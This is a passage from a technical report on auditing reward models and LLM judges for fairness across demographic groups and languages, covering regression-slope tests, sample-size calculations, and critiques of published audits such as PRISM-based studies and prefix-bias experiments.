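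The slope βg is 1 if the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the group's choices correctly, and lower if the group chooses the higher-scored response less often than the formula predicts. To compare two groups in one equation, the auditor replaces βg with β + δG, where G is again 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The difference between the two groups' slopes is then δ.

No published audit appears to have run this test in full on people's choices. Li and colleagues compared agreement rates, and the closest work, Raj's *PEBS* (2026), uses ratings of single responses. The form of the equation has precedents. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a clinician-annotated mental health data set, fits a Bradley-Terry model with a slope and an offset for each annotator, but only to get cleaner scores for the answers. The zero-intercept proof, numerical examples and sample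 sizes below are this report's own derivations from the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Why the intercept must be zero

Cleary's test looks for differences in both slope and intercept, so an auditor might add an intercept for each group:

log-odds that a person prefers *a* to *b* = αg + βg*m*

But it is usually arbitrary which response is *a* and which is *b*. Swapping them changes the margin from *m* to −*m*, so the equation gives αg − βg*m* as the log-odds of choosing the response that was originally *b*. Those log-odds must also equal −αg − βg*m*, the negative of the original log-odds, because odds of 3 to 1 in favor of one response are odds of 1 to 3 in favor of the other. The two expressions are equal only if αg is zero.

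So if the two responses are in arbitrary order, one group's line can be steeper than another's but not higher. The proof assumes that people always choose one of the two responses. An auditor can exclude ties or use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that includes them.

Many preference data sets list the chosen response first, so the outcome is the same in every row. If an auditor fits an intercept to such data, its estimate grows without limit. Leaving out the intercept solves this, and the order of the responses then doesn't affect the slope.

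The proof also assumes that the margin changes sign when the responses swap places. This always holds for a reward model that scores each response separately, but an LLM judge that reads both together may favor whichever comes first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of language models' decisions in hiring and two other domains, found that being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. An auditor can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two margins. If the judge rates *a* higher by 1.5 points when *a* comes first and by 0.5 when it comes second, the average margin is 1.

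### Adding a feature

The intercept has a meaning if the auditor orders the responses in each pair by some feature. For example, if *a* is always the longer response, the intercept is the log-odds that the group chooses the longer response when the two rewards are equal. The auditor could also order pairs by which response is more formal or which one refuses the request.

A more flexible method is to leave the order arbitrary and add a term for the feature:

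log-odds that a person prefers *a* to *b* = βg*m* + γg*z*

Here *z* is 1 if only *a* has the feature, −1 if only *b* has it, and 0 otherwise. For length, *z* is 1 if *a* is longer and −1 if *b* is longer. Swapping the responses reverses the signs of both *m* and *z*, so this equation is consistent with the proof.

The first section described a group that, at a margin of 2, chose the higher-scored response 95% of the time when it was the longer one and 81% when it was the shorter. Those percentages correspond to log-odds of 2.94 and 1.45, so

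2β + γ = 2.94

2β − γ = 1.45

The solution is β = 1.10 and γ = 0.75. If two responses had equal rewards, this group would choose the longer one 68% of the time. Dividing γ by β shows that the model would have to add about 0.7 reward points to the longer response to match the group's choices. The other group in that example had no preference for longer responses, so its slope is 1 and its γ is 0. If the auditor left out the length term, both groups would have a slope of 1 and the auditor would find no difference between them.

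A difference in γ between the groups is the evidence of differential prediction. A nonzero γ in one group is not enough, because if γ were 0.75 in both groups, the reward model would undervalue length for everybody.

Even that difference may not reflect a preference for length itself, because longer answers are often more thorough and one group may value thoroughness more. Random error in the rewards causes another problem, as noisy test scores did for the college. If longer answers are better on average, length carries information about quality that a noisy reward misses, so it will help predict the choices even of people who care only about quality. This inflates γ in both groups, but not necessarily by the same amount.

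An auditor should choose the features before looking at the results, because testing 20 features at the usual 0.05 significance level would produce one significant group difference on average by chance alone. Aguinis and Culpepper's method of comparing models also works here, with feature terms in place of intercepts, if the auditor tests each model on people whose choices were not used to fit it.

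### Similar gaps with different causes

Suppose three groups judge pairs that all have a margin of either 0.5 or 2.

| Group | Slope | Share of pairs with margin 0.5; 2 | Agreement at margin 0.5; 2 | Overall agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 50%; 50% | 62%; 88% | 75% |
| Second | 1 | 80%; 20% | 62%; 88% | 67% |
| Third | 0.5 | 50%; 50% | 56%; 73% | 65% |

Only the third group has a different slope. The model predicts the second group's choices as well as the first group's at each margin. It agrees with the second group less often overall because that group judged more pairs in which the responses had similar scores. Perhaps its members asked questions that AI systems answer in much the same way. An audit of agreement rates would not show this difference between the second and third groups, and would find that the model serves them about equally badly.

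Equal agreement rates can also hide a difference. If the third group had judged pairs with margins of 1 and 4 instead, its agreement rate would be 75%, the same as the first group's.

Halving the margins to match the third group's slope would not improve its agreement rate, because multiplying all the margins by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. Raj proves this for adjustments to individual people's lines and confirms it on real data, where the reward model's accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the adjustment. Changing γ can affect the agreement rate, because a bonus for length can reverse the ranking of a pair.

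A low slope still matters, because the group benefits less from higher rewards. If training replaces a response with one that scores 2 points higher, 88% of the first group's choices would favor the new response, but only 73% of the third group's.

### What a low slope means

A low slope can mean that a group cares less about what the model rewards, or that more of what drives its choices is missing from the equation. Suppose a person's preference for *a* over *b* equals *k* × *m* plus other influences with a spread of *s*, and the person chooses *a* if the total is positive. Choices depend only on the ratio *k*/*s*, so halving *k* or doubling *s* would turn a slope of 1 into 0.5. The other influences include people's inconsistency, which a later section discusses, and consistent tastes that the reward omits, such as the liking for length described above. Leaving that out lowered the group's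 slope from 1.10 to 1.

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) shows how a difference in unexplained variation between groups can mislead researchers. Among 301 male and 177 female biochemists, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a significant difference. When Allison allowed the unexplained variation to differ between the sexes, the difference was no longer significant. But the estimated effect of an article was still much smaller for women, so the data weren't enough to tell whether the effect really differed by sex.

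Allison's method works only if at least one other predictor has the same underlying effect in both groups. An auditor would have to assume, for example, that factual accuracy matters equally to both groups, which is hard to defend when the audit is meant to find out whether they value different things.

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, replied that most researchers don't need to worry about this. They think the problem arises only if the researcher wants to know about the hidden quantity itself, which here is how much more someone likes *a*. In that case, they recommend measuring it better. They mention the utilities behind people's choices as an example of such a quantity.

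Both papers are relevant to audits of reward models, but for different claims. An auditor can compare the slopes as they are to test whether a margin of 2 predicts two groups' choices equally well, because the answer doesn't depend on why a slope is low. To claim that a group cares less about what the model rewards, the auditor has to separate *k* from *s*, which requires further evidence, such as repeated choices by the same people on the same pairs.

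Asking people how strongly they prefer a response may not show whether the gap in reward is larger or only larger relative to noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences among some annotators predicted another annotator's choice, and concluded that its test could not distinguish the two.

For the first kind of claim, probabilities are easier to interpret than slopes. *Using predictions to compare groups in regression models for binary outcomes* (Long and Mustillo, 2018) recommends comparing groups by their predicted probabilities, partly because these don't depend on how the model separates *k* from *s*. At a margin of 2, the predicted probabilities for the first and third groups differ by 15 percentage points.

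A group's choices may also not follow the logistic curve. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula some of the time and otherwise chooses at random. If a group's members chose at random 40% of the time, they would choose the higher-scored response 57% of the time at a margin of 0.5 and 73% at a margin of 2, almost exactly like a group with a slope of 0.5. The two groups differ at large margins, such as 6, where the group with the lower slope would choose the higher-scored response 95% of the time and the partly random group only 80%. An auditor should therefore plot each group's choices against the margin before relying on a single slope.

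### Several choices from each person

Preference data usually contain many choices by the same person, and those choices are not independent. If one woman in the sample strongly dislikes bulleted lists, she may disagree with the reward model in dozens of pairs, but those disagreements are evidence about only one woman's taste.

Turning ratings into pairs makes the problem worse. When a person rates four responses to a prompt, those four ratings produce six pairs. Li and colleagues formed pairs this way and used a chi-squared test on them to look for group differences. That test normally treats each pair as independent, so their very small p-values probably overstate the evidence.

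An auditor can correct for this with clustered standard errors, which treat all of a person's choices as a single cluster, or with a random-slopes model, which gives each person their own slope that varies around the group's average. The random-slopes model also estimates how much people's slopes differ within a group. If individual slopes range from 0.2 to 1.8 in both groups and the averages differ by only 0.1, knowing a user's group barely helps predict that user's slope.

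Fitting a separate slope to each person without such a model works badly. If people agree with the reward model on 75% of pairs, about a quarter of those who make five choices will agree every time, and their best-fitting slope will be infinite. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) estimated several weights for each annotator in simulations, and even 20 choices could produce infinite estimates. The researchers penalized large values to prevent this.

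The audit should use people whose choices did not train the reward model. Otherwise the model may have learned their individual tastes, and its accuracy for a group that contributed more of the training data would overstate its accuracy for new users from that group. Raj's reward model was right on 64.0% of pairs from people outside its training data, compared with the 68.3% above, which came mostly from people whose choices had helped train it. The two sets of pairs also differed in other ways, so learning individual tastes may explain only part of the gap.

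### How much data an audit needs

How precisely the slope can be estimated depends on the margins as well as the number of choices. When the model predicts a probability *p* for one response, a choice between responses with margin *m* adds *m*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the information about the slope, and the variance of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total. At a slope of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 adds 0.06 and a pair with a margin of 2 adds 0.42, seven times as much. Pairs with much larger margins add less, because nearly everyone makes the same choice.

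The next table shows how many independent choices are needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a slope difference at the usual significance level, assuming margins of 0.5 and 2 are equally common.

| Slopes | Share choosing the higher-scored response at a margin of 2 | Choices needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 88%; 73% | 200 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 88%; 83% | 1,450 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 88%; 86% | 6,150 |

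For the middle row, comparing the groups' agreement rates would take about 2,300 choices per group, because the uninformative close pairs count as much as the others. If 80% of the pairs had a margin of 0.5, the slope test would take about 2,700. Range restriction causes the same loss of power in test data. But an auditor who collects new choices can select pairs with margins near 2, because selecting on the predictor does not change a correctly specified line.

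These numbers are too low when each person makes several choices. Suppose slopes vary between people in each group with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person makes 20 choices. Detecting the difference between slopes of 1 and 0.8 would then take about 170 people per group, or 3,400 choices. With fewer than about 100 people per group, no number of choices would be enough, because the sample of people would be too small to represent the group.

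An audit that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so the auditor should decide in advance what difference would matter. If that is a slope difference of 0.2, the auditor can run an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. An interval from −0.10 to 0.15 would be evidence that any difference is too small to matter, while one from −0.10 to 0.35 would be inconclusive. If the slopes were equal, the auditor would need about 1,800 independent choices per group for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

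*The Audit Decides the Verdict* used a test of this kind. The researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.067 positions in a ranking of job candidates would be negligible, and their data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. The result is weaker because they collected some of the data after seeing an earlier estimate, as they disclosed.

### Small and overlapping groups

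Many audits report the largest gap between any two groups, and chance inflates this figure. Suppose a reward model's true agreement rate is 65% for each of six groups, and the auditor has 400 independent pairs from each. The largest observed gap will still average about 6 percentage points. An auditor can estimate this effect by shuffling the group labels among people many times and recording the largest gap each time.

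Combining characteristics quickly produces groups too small to study alone. Five age bands, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 60 combinations, some of which may contain only a few people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which compares how much different people like various AI models, handles this by adding up separate adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics. An auditor could build each group's slope the same way, estimating 12 adjustments instead of 60 separate slopes.

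Such a model assumes that the adjustments can be added together, so it would miss a problem that affects older Black raters but not older raters or Black raters in general. It also usually pulls estimates for small groups toward the average, so a small group that is different may look typical. An auditor can report the unadjusted estimate, which has a much wider interval, beside the adjusted one.

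*FairTree* (2026) instead searches for groups. Its method, adapted from research on differential item functioning, splits people by combinations of characteristics and presents the resulting groups as a decision tree. An auditor who finds a group this way should confirm the result in a new sample of people, because a search through many combinations will turn up some differences by chance.

### When people rate single responses

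If people rate responses one at a time, the original regression equation works almost unchanged. The group's rating is the criterion and the reward is the predictor. The intercept is meaningful again because there are no pairs whose order can be swapped.

Raj did this for individuals, using PRISM, a public collection in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 people and pulled the less certain estimates toward the average. Compared with a single line for everyone, the individual lines reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Letting only the intercepts vary reduced the error by 7.5%, while letting only the slopes vary reduced it by 0.7%. So people differed mainly in how generously they rated, which doesn't affect their choices between two responses.

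Raj then tested whether the slopes and intercepts differed by age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English. Only the difference in intercepts by gender remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, that would be a gap of about 3 points on the 100-point scale. Raj measures rewards relative to each person's own average, so the intercept is that person's average rating. The gap may therefore reflect differences in the quality of the responses men and women saw, rather than in how they use the scale.

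This is the best available evidence that slopes differ little between demographic groups, but it is not conclusive because Raj reports no equivalence test and most of the people had helped train the reward model. Explained variance also makes differences for small groups look negligible, as it did in the College Board's data.

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) studied a further problem with ratings from LLM judges. They compared the ratings of 33 judge configurations (combinations of a model, a prompt and settings) with those of US workers, who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of at least 7 meant that the response was usable without edits.

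All 33 configurations ranked responses better than chance, and 25 matched the workers' order on at least 60% of pairs. But the workers rated 61.1% of the responses as usable, while the share that the judges rated as usable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge each ranked about 60% of pairs correctly, but their average ratings were 4.4 points apart.

Lyu and Thompson also prove that scores can rank responses correctly and still have errors of scale of any size. Multiplying all the scores for a task's responses by a positive number and adding a constant keeps their order but can change their average to any value. For example, if a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge has ranked them perfectly, but the worker considers three of them usable and the judge's scores imply that none are.

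A correct average isn't enough either. One judge's average rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its scores were bunched near the cutoff, and 78.4% of them were at least 7.

Recalibrating the judges on workers' ratings removed nearly all of the average error, but the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Since each response had only one rating, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rest was disagreement among workers. They also didn't compare demographic groups in their main analysis, and recalibrating on everyone's ratings could leave group differences in place. Suppose that, for responses with the same judge score, 80% of raters give an average of 7.2 and the other 20% give 6.2. A recalibrated judge would predict 7.0, which makes its average error zero but overpredicts the smaller group's ratings by 0.8.

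That gap could mean that the smaller group likes the responses less or that it rates everything more harshly. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used a model from psychological testing, the many-facet Rasch model, that separates the quality of a text from the severity of whoever rates it. In simplified form,

log-odds of the next higher rating = quality − rater's severity − difficulty of that step

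The researchers could estimate severity because several raters had scored the same summaries. An auditor could likewise estimate each group's severity by having two groups rate the same responses. These estimates wouldn't show whether a group with high severity uses the scale harshly or dislikes AI responses in general. But severity cancels out when people choose between two responses. If the group's choices follow the same line as everyone else's, the reward model or judge ranks responses as well for that group as for others.

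## Do reward models and LLM judges agree less often with some groups?

Reward models probably agree less often with people from some parts of the world than others. The largest published gaps, up to 16 percentage points, are between religious groups in the most extensive audit, but some of those groups had only three to six members, so the gaps are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Differences by location are smaller but harder to explain by chance. Most of the evidence on LLM judges is about whether they mark answers correctly in different languages, and much less is about whether they agree with different people's preferences.

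### Who took part in PRISM

Most of what researchers know about reward models and rater groups comes from PRISM, the collection of ratings that Raj also used. Researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere released it in 2024. Participants completed a survey about themselves and the qualities they value in an AI's answers, such as creativity, factuality and safety. Most of them then talked with language models and rated the responses. The collection covers 21 models and 8,011 conversations.

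Li and colleagues' group sizes add up to 1,396 people, who sent about 19 prompts each. About 59% were native English speakers, 64% were white, and 62% lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe. Only 29 were Muslim, five were Hindu and three were Sikh, so PRISM is a poor basis for claims about how well a reward model works for those groups worldwide.

Participants also wrote their own prompts. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about values or a controversial subject. About 44% of the prompts from Asia came from open conversations, compared with 38% of those from Latin America and the Caribbean. A reward model may therefore agree less with one group because of what its members asked about rather than what they prefer.

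Groups in the survey differed in what they valued, most clearly by religion, location and ethnicity. Black participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalization. Differences like these could lead a reward model to agree less with some groups, but we can only tell whether it does by comparing its choices with theirs.

### The audit of nine reward models

Li and colleagues tested nine publicly available models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One of them, RISE-Judge, is a language model trained as a judge. For each of nine characteristics, the researchers reported the largest difference in agreement rate between any two groups. Across the models, this gap ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion.

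As the previous section explained, chance inflates the largest gap, and chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If ten groups all have a true agreement rate of 65% and each contributes 200 independent comparisons, each observed rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The highest and lowest observed rates will then differ by about three standard errors on average, or about 10 points.

PRISM's groups range from three people to nearly 900. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from these sizes. It assumes that every group has a true agreement rate of 65%, that individuals vary around that rate with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that each prompt yields 2.2 pairs. If individuals didn't vary, the expected gaps would be about a third smaller.

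| Characteristic | Groups | People in smallest group | Largest gap in points: range over nine models | Largest gap in points: average | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 7 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 6 |
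| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 11 |

The religion gaps are the largest in the audit, but on average they are about what chance would produce, and the education gaps are smaller than expected by chance. The gaps by location and age stand out more because they average nearly twice what chance would produce, and even the smallest groups have dozens of people. The gap by English proficiency is also larger than expected by chance, but the group with basic English has only five people.

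All nine models were tested on the same people's choices, so their similar patterns are not independent evidence. If the three Sikh participants happened to have unusual tastes, most of the models would disagree with them because of who was sampled.

### What the significance tests add

Li and colleagues also ran chi-squared tests, which take group size into account, so a group of three is less likely to distort the results. At the 0.05 level, they found significant differences by ethnicity for all nine models; by location, religion, age and employment for eight; by gender for four; and by education for two.

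The p-values are probably too small because each person made many choices. A simple correction is to divide the test statistic by the factor by which repeated choices inflate the variance. If that factor were 3, the p-value for location for the reward model FsfairX would rise from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to about 0.0001, which is still strong evidence of a difference. The p-value for religion would rise from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to just under 0.05, so that result is much more fragile. The ethnicity result for this model would also remain significant, so there may be real differences among the larger ethnic groups, even though an auditor can learn little about them from the largest gap.

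Another problem is that the published formula treats a tie as a preference for whichever response comes second. A reward model will match that supposed preference about half the time, so ties pull a group's agreement rate toward 50%. Suppose a model ranks 70% of clear preferences correctly. It would agree with 69% of the choices of a group that rates 5% of pairs equal, but only 66% for a group that rates 20% equal, even though it predicts both groups' clear preferences equally well.

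Ties or the order of the responses probably affected some of the agreement rates. Li and colleagues also report gaps in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of agreement that allows for how often each answer occurs. If ties were rare and the responses were in random order, MCC would equal twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the largest gap in MCC would be about twice the largest gap in agreement. When people were grouped by location, the largest MCC gap was less than 1.7 times the largest agreement gap for eight of the nine models. We can't tell from the published figures which groups gained or lost.

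Li and colleagues suggest that location matters because companies hire many of their raters in a few countries. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because the data sets used to train reward models don't usually record who made each choice. Training data seems to matter in some way. RM-Mistral and Eurus were built from the same language model with different preference data, and their location gaps were 8.1 and 5.1 points.

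The researchers also saw signs that larger models were fairer, but warned that differences in training data might explain this. The largest model had the smallest gap by age (1.0 point) but the largest by religion (16.1 points). Nine models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

To check the location result, the researchers used reward models to score statements from CIVICS, a collection of statements on civic issues from several countries. The models scored statements from some countries higher than those from others. This result compares groups of statements, so it can't confirm that the models agree less often with people who live in some of those countries.

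### Lower agreement or a different line?

The audit shows only differences in agreement. Lower agreement can come from a flatter regression line or from judging more close pairs, as the three groups in the previous section illustrated. For the first of those groups, reducing the slope from 1 to 0.7 would lower agreement by about 6 points, roughly the average location gap. Increasing the share of pairs with the smaller margin from half to 73% would lower it by about as much.

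PRISM has the data needed to tell these explanations apart. An auditor could score the responses with each public reward model, fit the slopes, and treat each person's choices as a cluster. Given the group sizes above, this should work reasonably well for location and age, but hardly at all for religion beyond the Christian and non-religious participants.

Raj's analysis comes closest to such a test, and it found no significant difference in slope by region or age. The location gaps might therefore come from the mix of pairs. But Raj's reward model was trained on choices by most of the same people, while the nine models in the audit were trained on other people's choices, so their slopes could differ by location even if those of Raj's model do not.

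### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Elle tested whether seven open reward models, all from 2023, give higher scores to the opinions of some demographic groups than to those of others. Opinions are not the same as preferences between responses, and the results describe systems several generations behind current ones.

The main data came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked in US surveys. It includes the answers of 60 groups, defined by 12 characteristics such as income, religion and political party. Elle gave each reward model a question with each possible answer in turn, and converted the rewards into shares:

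share for an answer = e^(its reward) / sum of e^(reward) over all the answers

Suppose a question has four answers, from "definitely" to "definitely not", and their rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The shares are then 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Suppose also that a group of people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Elle compares the two distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 0.49 steps out of a possible 3, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.49/3, or 0.84. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Elle averages the scores over all the questions, then ranks the groups for each model.

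The scores varied more between models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for a model called Beaver to 0.93 for one called Pythia-7B. Elle used a different distance measure for PRISM because its answers have no natural order.

The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. It was above 0.9 for income groups and about 0.8 for age groups and political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models aligned best with people from the American South and those with less formal education. They also aligned relatively well with people with family incomes under $30,000. They aligned relatively poorly with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes. On PRISM, the rank correlations were lower, from 0.08 to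 0.66 depending on the characteristic.

Elle found the differences between groups in OpinionQA highly significant. The paper gives the same test statistic, 295.7, for PRISM, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

The measure has a weakness that could explain much of this pattern. Doubling all four rewards in the example would not change how the answers rank, but it would make the model's shares more extreme and lower its alignment with the group from 0.84 to 0.72. A model that gave all four answers the same reward would have shares of 25% each. Its alignment would be 0.95 with a group that split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and 0.64 with a group that split 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%.

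A nearly indifferent model will therefore appear closest to groups whose members disagree among themselves and furthest from groups with strong shared views. This could explain why people at the political extremes ranked low and why the groups ranked in a similar order across models. Comparing each group with a model that gives every answer an equal share would show how much of the result this effect leaves unexplained.

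Even a sound version of this measure would be indirect evidence about preferences. A committed conservative might want a chatbot to give a balanced answer on gun control, and so prefer responses that don't match any group's opinion. Elle's results are not agreement rates on people's choices, and they don't give a regression line.

### Stereotypes and prompts that name a group

Elle's stereotype tests used two collections. One is BBQ, the source of the bombing question in the first section. Each BBQ question has two versions, one without enough evidence to answer it and one with enough. In the bombing question, the version with enough evidence says that the Christian has confessed. The answer the reward model scores highest counts as its choice, and whether that choice is correct doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

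Beaver and DeBERTa leaned toward the stereotyped answer, while the two Pythia models leaned toward answering that there was no way to know, even when the evidence settled the question. Beaver never gave that answer. When only the other two answers were offered, it picked the stereotyped one 55% of the time and the correct one 45% of the time. It seems to have understood the questions poorly, which makes its lean toward stereotypes hard to interpret. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women.

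StereoSet, the other collection, offers three ways to continue a sentence: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it, and one that is unrelated. Two of the more capable models, UltraRM and LLM-Blender, favored the stereotype. Beaver, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia model were about equally likely to choose any of the three, including the unrelated one. So a weak reward model can look unbiased on this test because it doesn't detect the stereotype.

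Elle then tried to bring the rewards closer to a particular group's opinions by naming the group in the prompt. Some prompts described a person, some told the model to answer as a member of the group, and some added a survey question about identity with its answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15). In most cases the rewards matched the group's opinions better without the added text. On StereoSet, the added text made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward stereotypes and DeBERTa less likely.

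These reward models output only a score, and their developers did not train them to take on a persona. An LLM judge, which follows written instructions, might respond better.

### LLM judges and demographic groups

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tests this for judges, using texts labeled by people from several groups. It compares a judge's distribution of labels with each group's own distribution, instead of checking the judge against the majority label as is usual. The judge labels the texts first with no demographic information and then with a profile that tells it whose point of view to take. The study found biases in both conditions. It also compared models before and after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) and identified the tuning as one source of bias when judges receive a profile. Like Elle's measure, this one captures the distance between distributions, so it can't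 show whether a judge's scores have a different slope for some groups.

Most tests of LLM judges can't address this question because they use one pool of annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, compared 54 judges with human annotators who were all from North America, and acknowledged that the annotators' judgments might reflect their own culture and language. A judge could match these annotators perfectly and still disagree with people elsewhere.

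*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2024 review that found only a few data sets with both each annotator's labels and information about the annotators. More have appeared since. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* recorded raters' age, ethnicity and politics, but it compared AI models and did not measure how accurate a reward model was for each group.

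The answer also depends on the task. According to Xu and Jurgens, gender, race, age and politics are related to how people judge whether a text is toxic, but demographic differences do not consistently explain judgments of sentiment or of how similar two words are. A judge that agrees equally with every group about sentiment may therefore still agree less with some groups about toxicity.

### Judges in different languages

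*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on judges by community. Native speakers in 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, wrote 6,191 riddles about their own culture. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and the answer is the "day of fate", November 9. The researchers collected answers from 28 model configurations, and native speakers in 57 of the communities marked 68,067 different answers. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, marked some of the same answers.

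The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two native speakers agreed on whether an answer was correct with a kappa of 0.80, and a judge and a native speaker agreed about as well, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81. But judge agreement varied between communities, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

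That range may overstate the disparity, because agreement between two native speakers varied even more, from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, in a comparison that covered only 19 communities. Part of the range is also chance. The larger comparison of judges with native speakers averaged about 445 answers per community, and with samples of that size, the lowest and highest of 57 kappas might differ by 0.15 even if the judges were equally good everywhere.

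Kappa also depends on how many answers are marked correct. Suppose a judge and a native speaker disagree about 5% of answers. If each marks half the answers correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90. If each marks only 10% correct, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.72. Swahili was one of the eight communities on whose riddles the models scored lowest, with average accuracy between 4% and 14%. This could partly explain its low kappa, although the researchers balanced their sample by score, which may have reduced the effect.

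Other errors are easier to attribute to the judges. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the official one, compared with about 5% of the answers the speakers had marked correct. A judge could therefore reject more good answers from a community with many local names for the same thing. The two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so adding a second judge would catch only some of them.

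Nguyen and colleagues tested judgments of correctness, with an official answer for comparison. Comparing two open-ended responses is harder, and some researchers are more pessimistic about LLM judges on that task. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu which found that LLM judges are inconsistent across languages and much less reliable in those with little text online.

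They designed their own translation test to avoid the problem. A model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three LLM judges compare the two English versions. On 300 comparisons, the average of the judges' scores correlated at 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators' scores. This is good evidence that the judges can compare English sentences. The result doesn't contradict Fu and Liu, because the judges didn't have to read Kinyarwanda or Fijian.

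The two findings may be compatible. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* usually had to check whether a short answer matched an official one, which requires less knowledge of a language than judging a long response. Also, the community with the lowest kappa speaks Swahili, which that study counts as a medium-resource language, not one of those with the least text online.

M-GATE's grammar test gives another reason for caution. Professional linguists wrote sentences in each language, half of them with an error, and the models had to identify which ones. The best model's MCC was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. The linguists had chosen sentences that fooled other models, so ordinary text would be easier. But a judge with this weakness could give high scores to responses that native speakers find clumsy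 or wrong. The test can't show which speakers such a judge would serve worst, because each language has its own sentences and Burkert and colleagues warn against comparing grammar scores between languages.

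## Do reward models score the same content differently when the dialect or group changes?

Reward models often score a text differently when someone changes only its dialect or adds a sentence about who wrote it. But whether the change raises or lowers the score varies between models and data sets, even for the same dialect.

These audits compare groups of texts, so they are evidence about measurement invariance (whether equally good texts have the same distribution of scores), not about how well a model predicts each group's choices. They are convincing only if the texts are equally good, which is easiest to defend when the researchers change very little between versions of a text.

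### One sentence about identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) made the smallest change to the text. They put "I am a woman." in front of one copy of a response and "I am a man." in front of another, then checked which copy the reward model favored. They ran the same test with "I am black," "I am white" and "I am hispanic," and with copies that had no added sentence. A model that ignored these sentences would favor each copy about half the time.

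They trained their own reward models, mostly on comments from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on each other's comments. In their main example, they used comments from a legal advice forum and built the model from Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. With no added sentences, the model picked the comment with more votes 79% of the time. The last two columns of the table show how that accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the two comments began with different added sentences.

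| First sentence; second sentence | Identical comments: how often the copy with the first sentence won | Accuracy change with the first sentence on the better comment | Accuracy change with the first sentence on the worse comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman; man | 90% | +5.8 | −9.2 |
| Woman; none | 99% | +9.0 | −18.0 |
| Man; none | 93% | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| Black; white | 79% | +7.2 | −10.2 |
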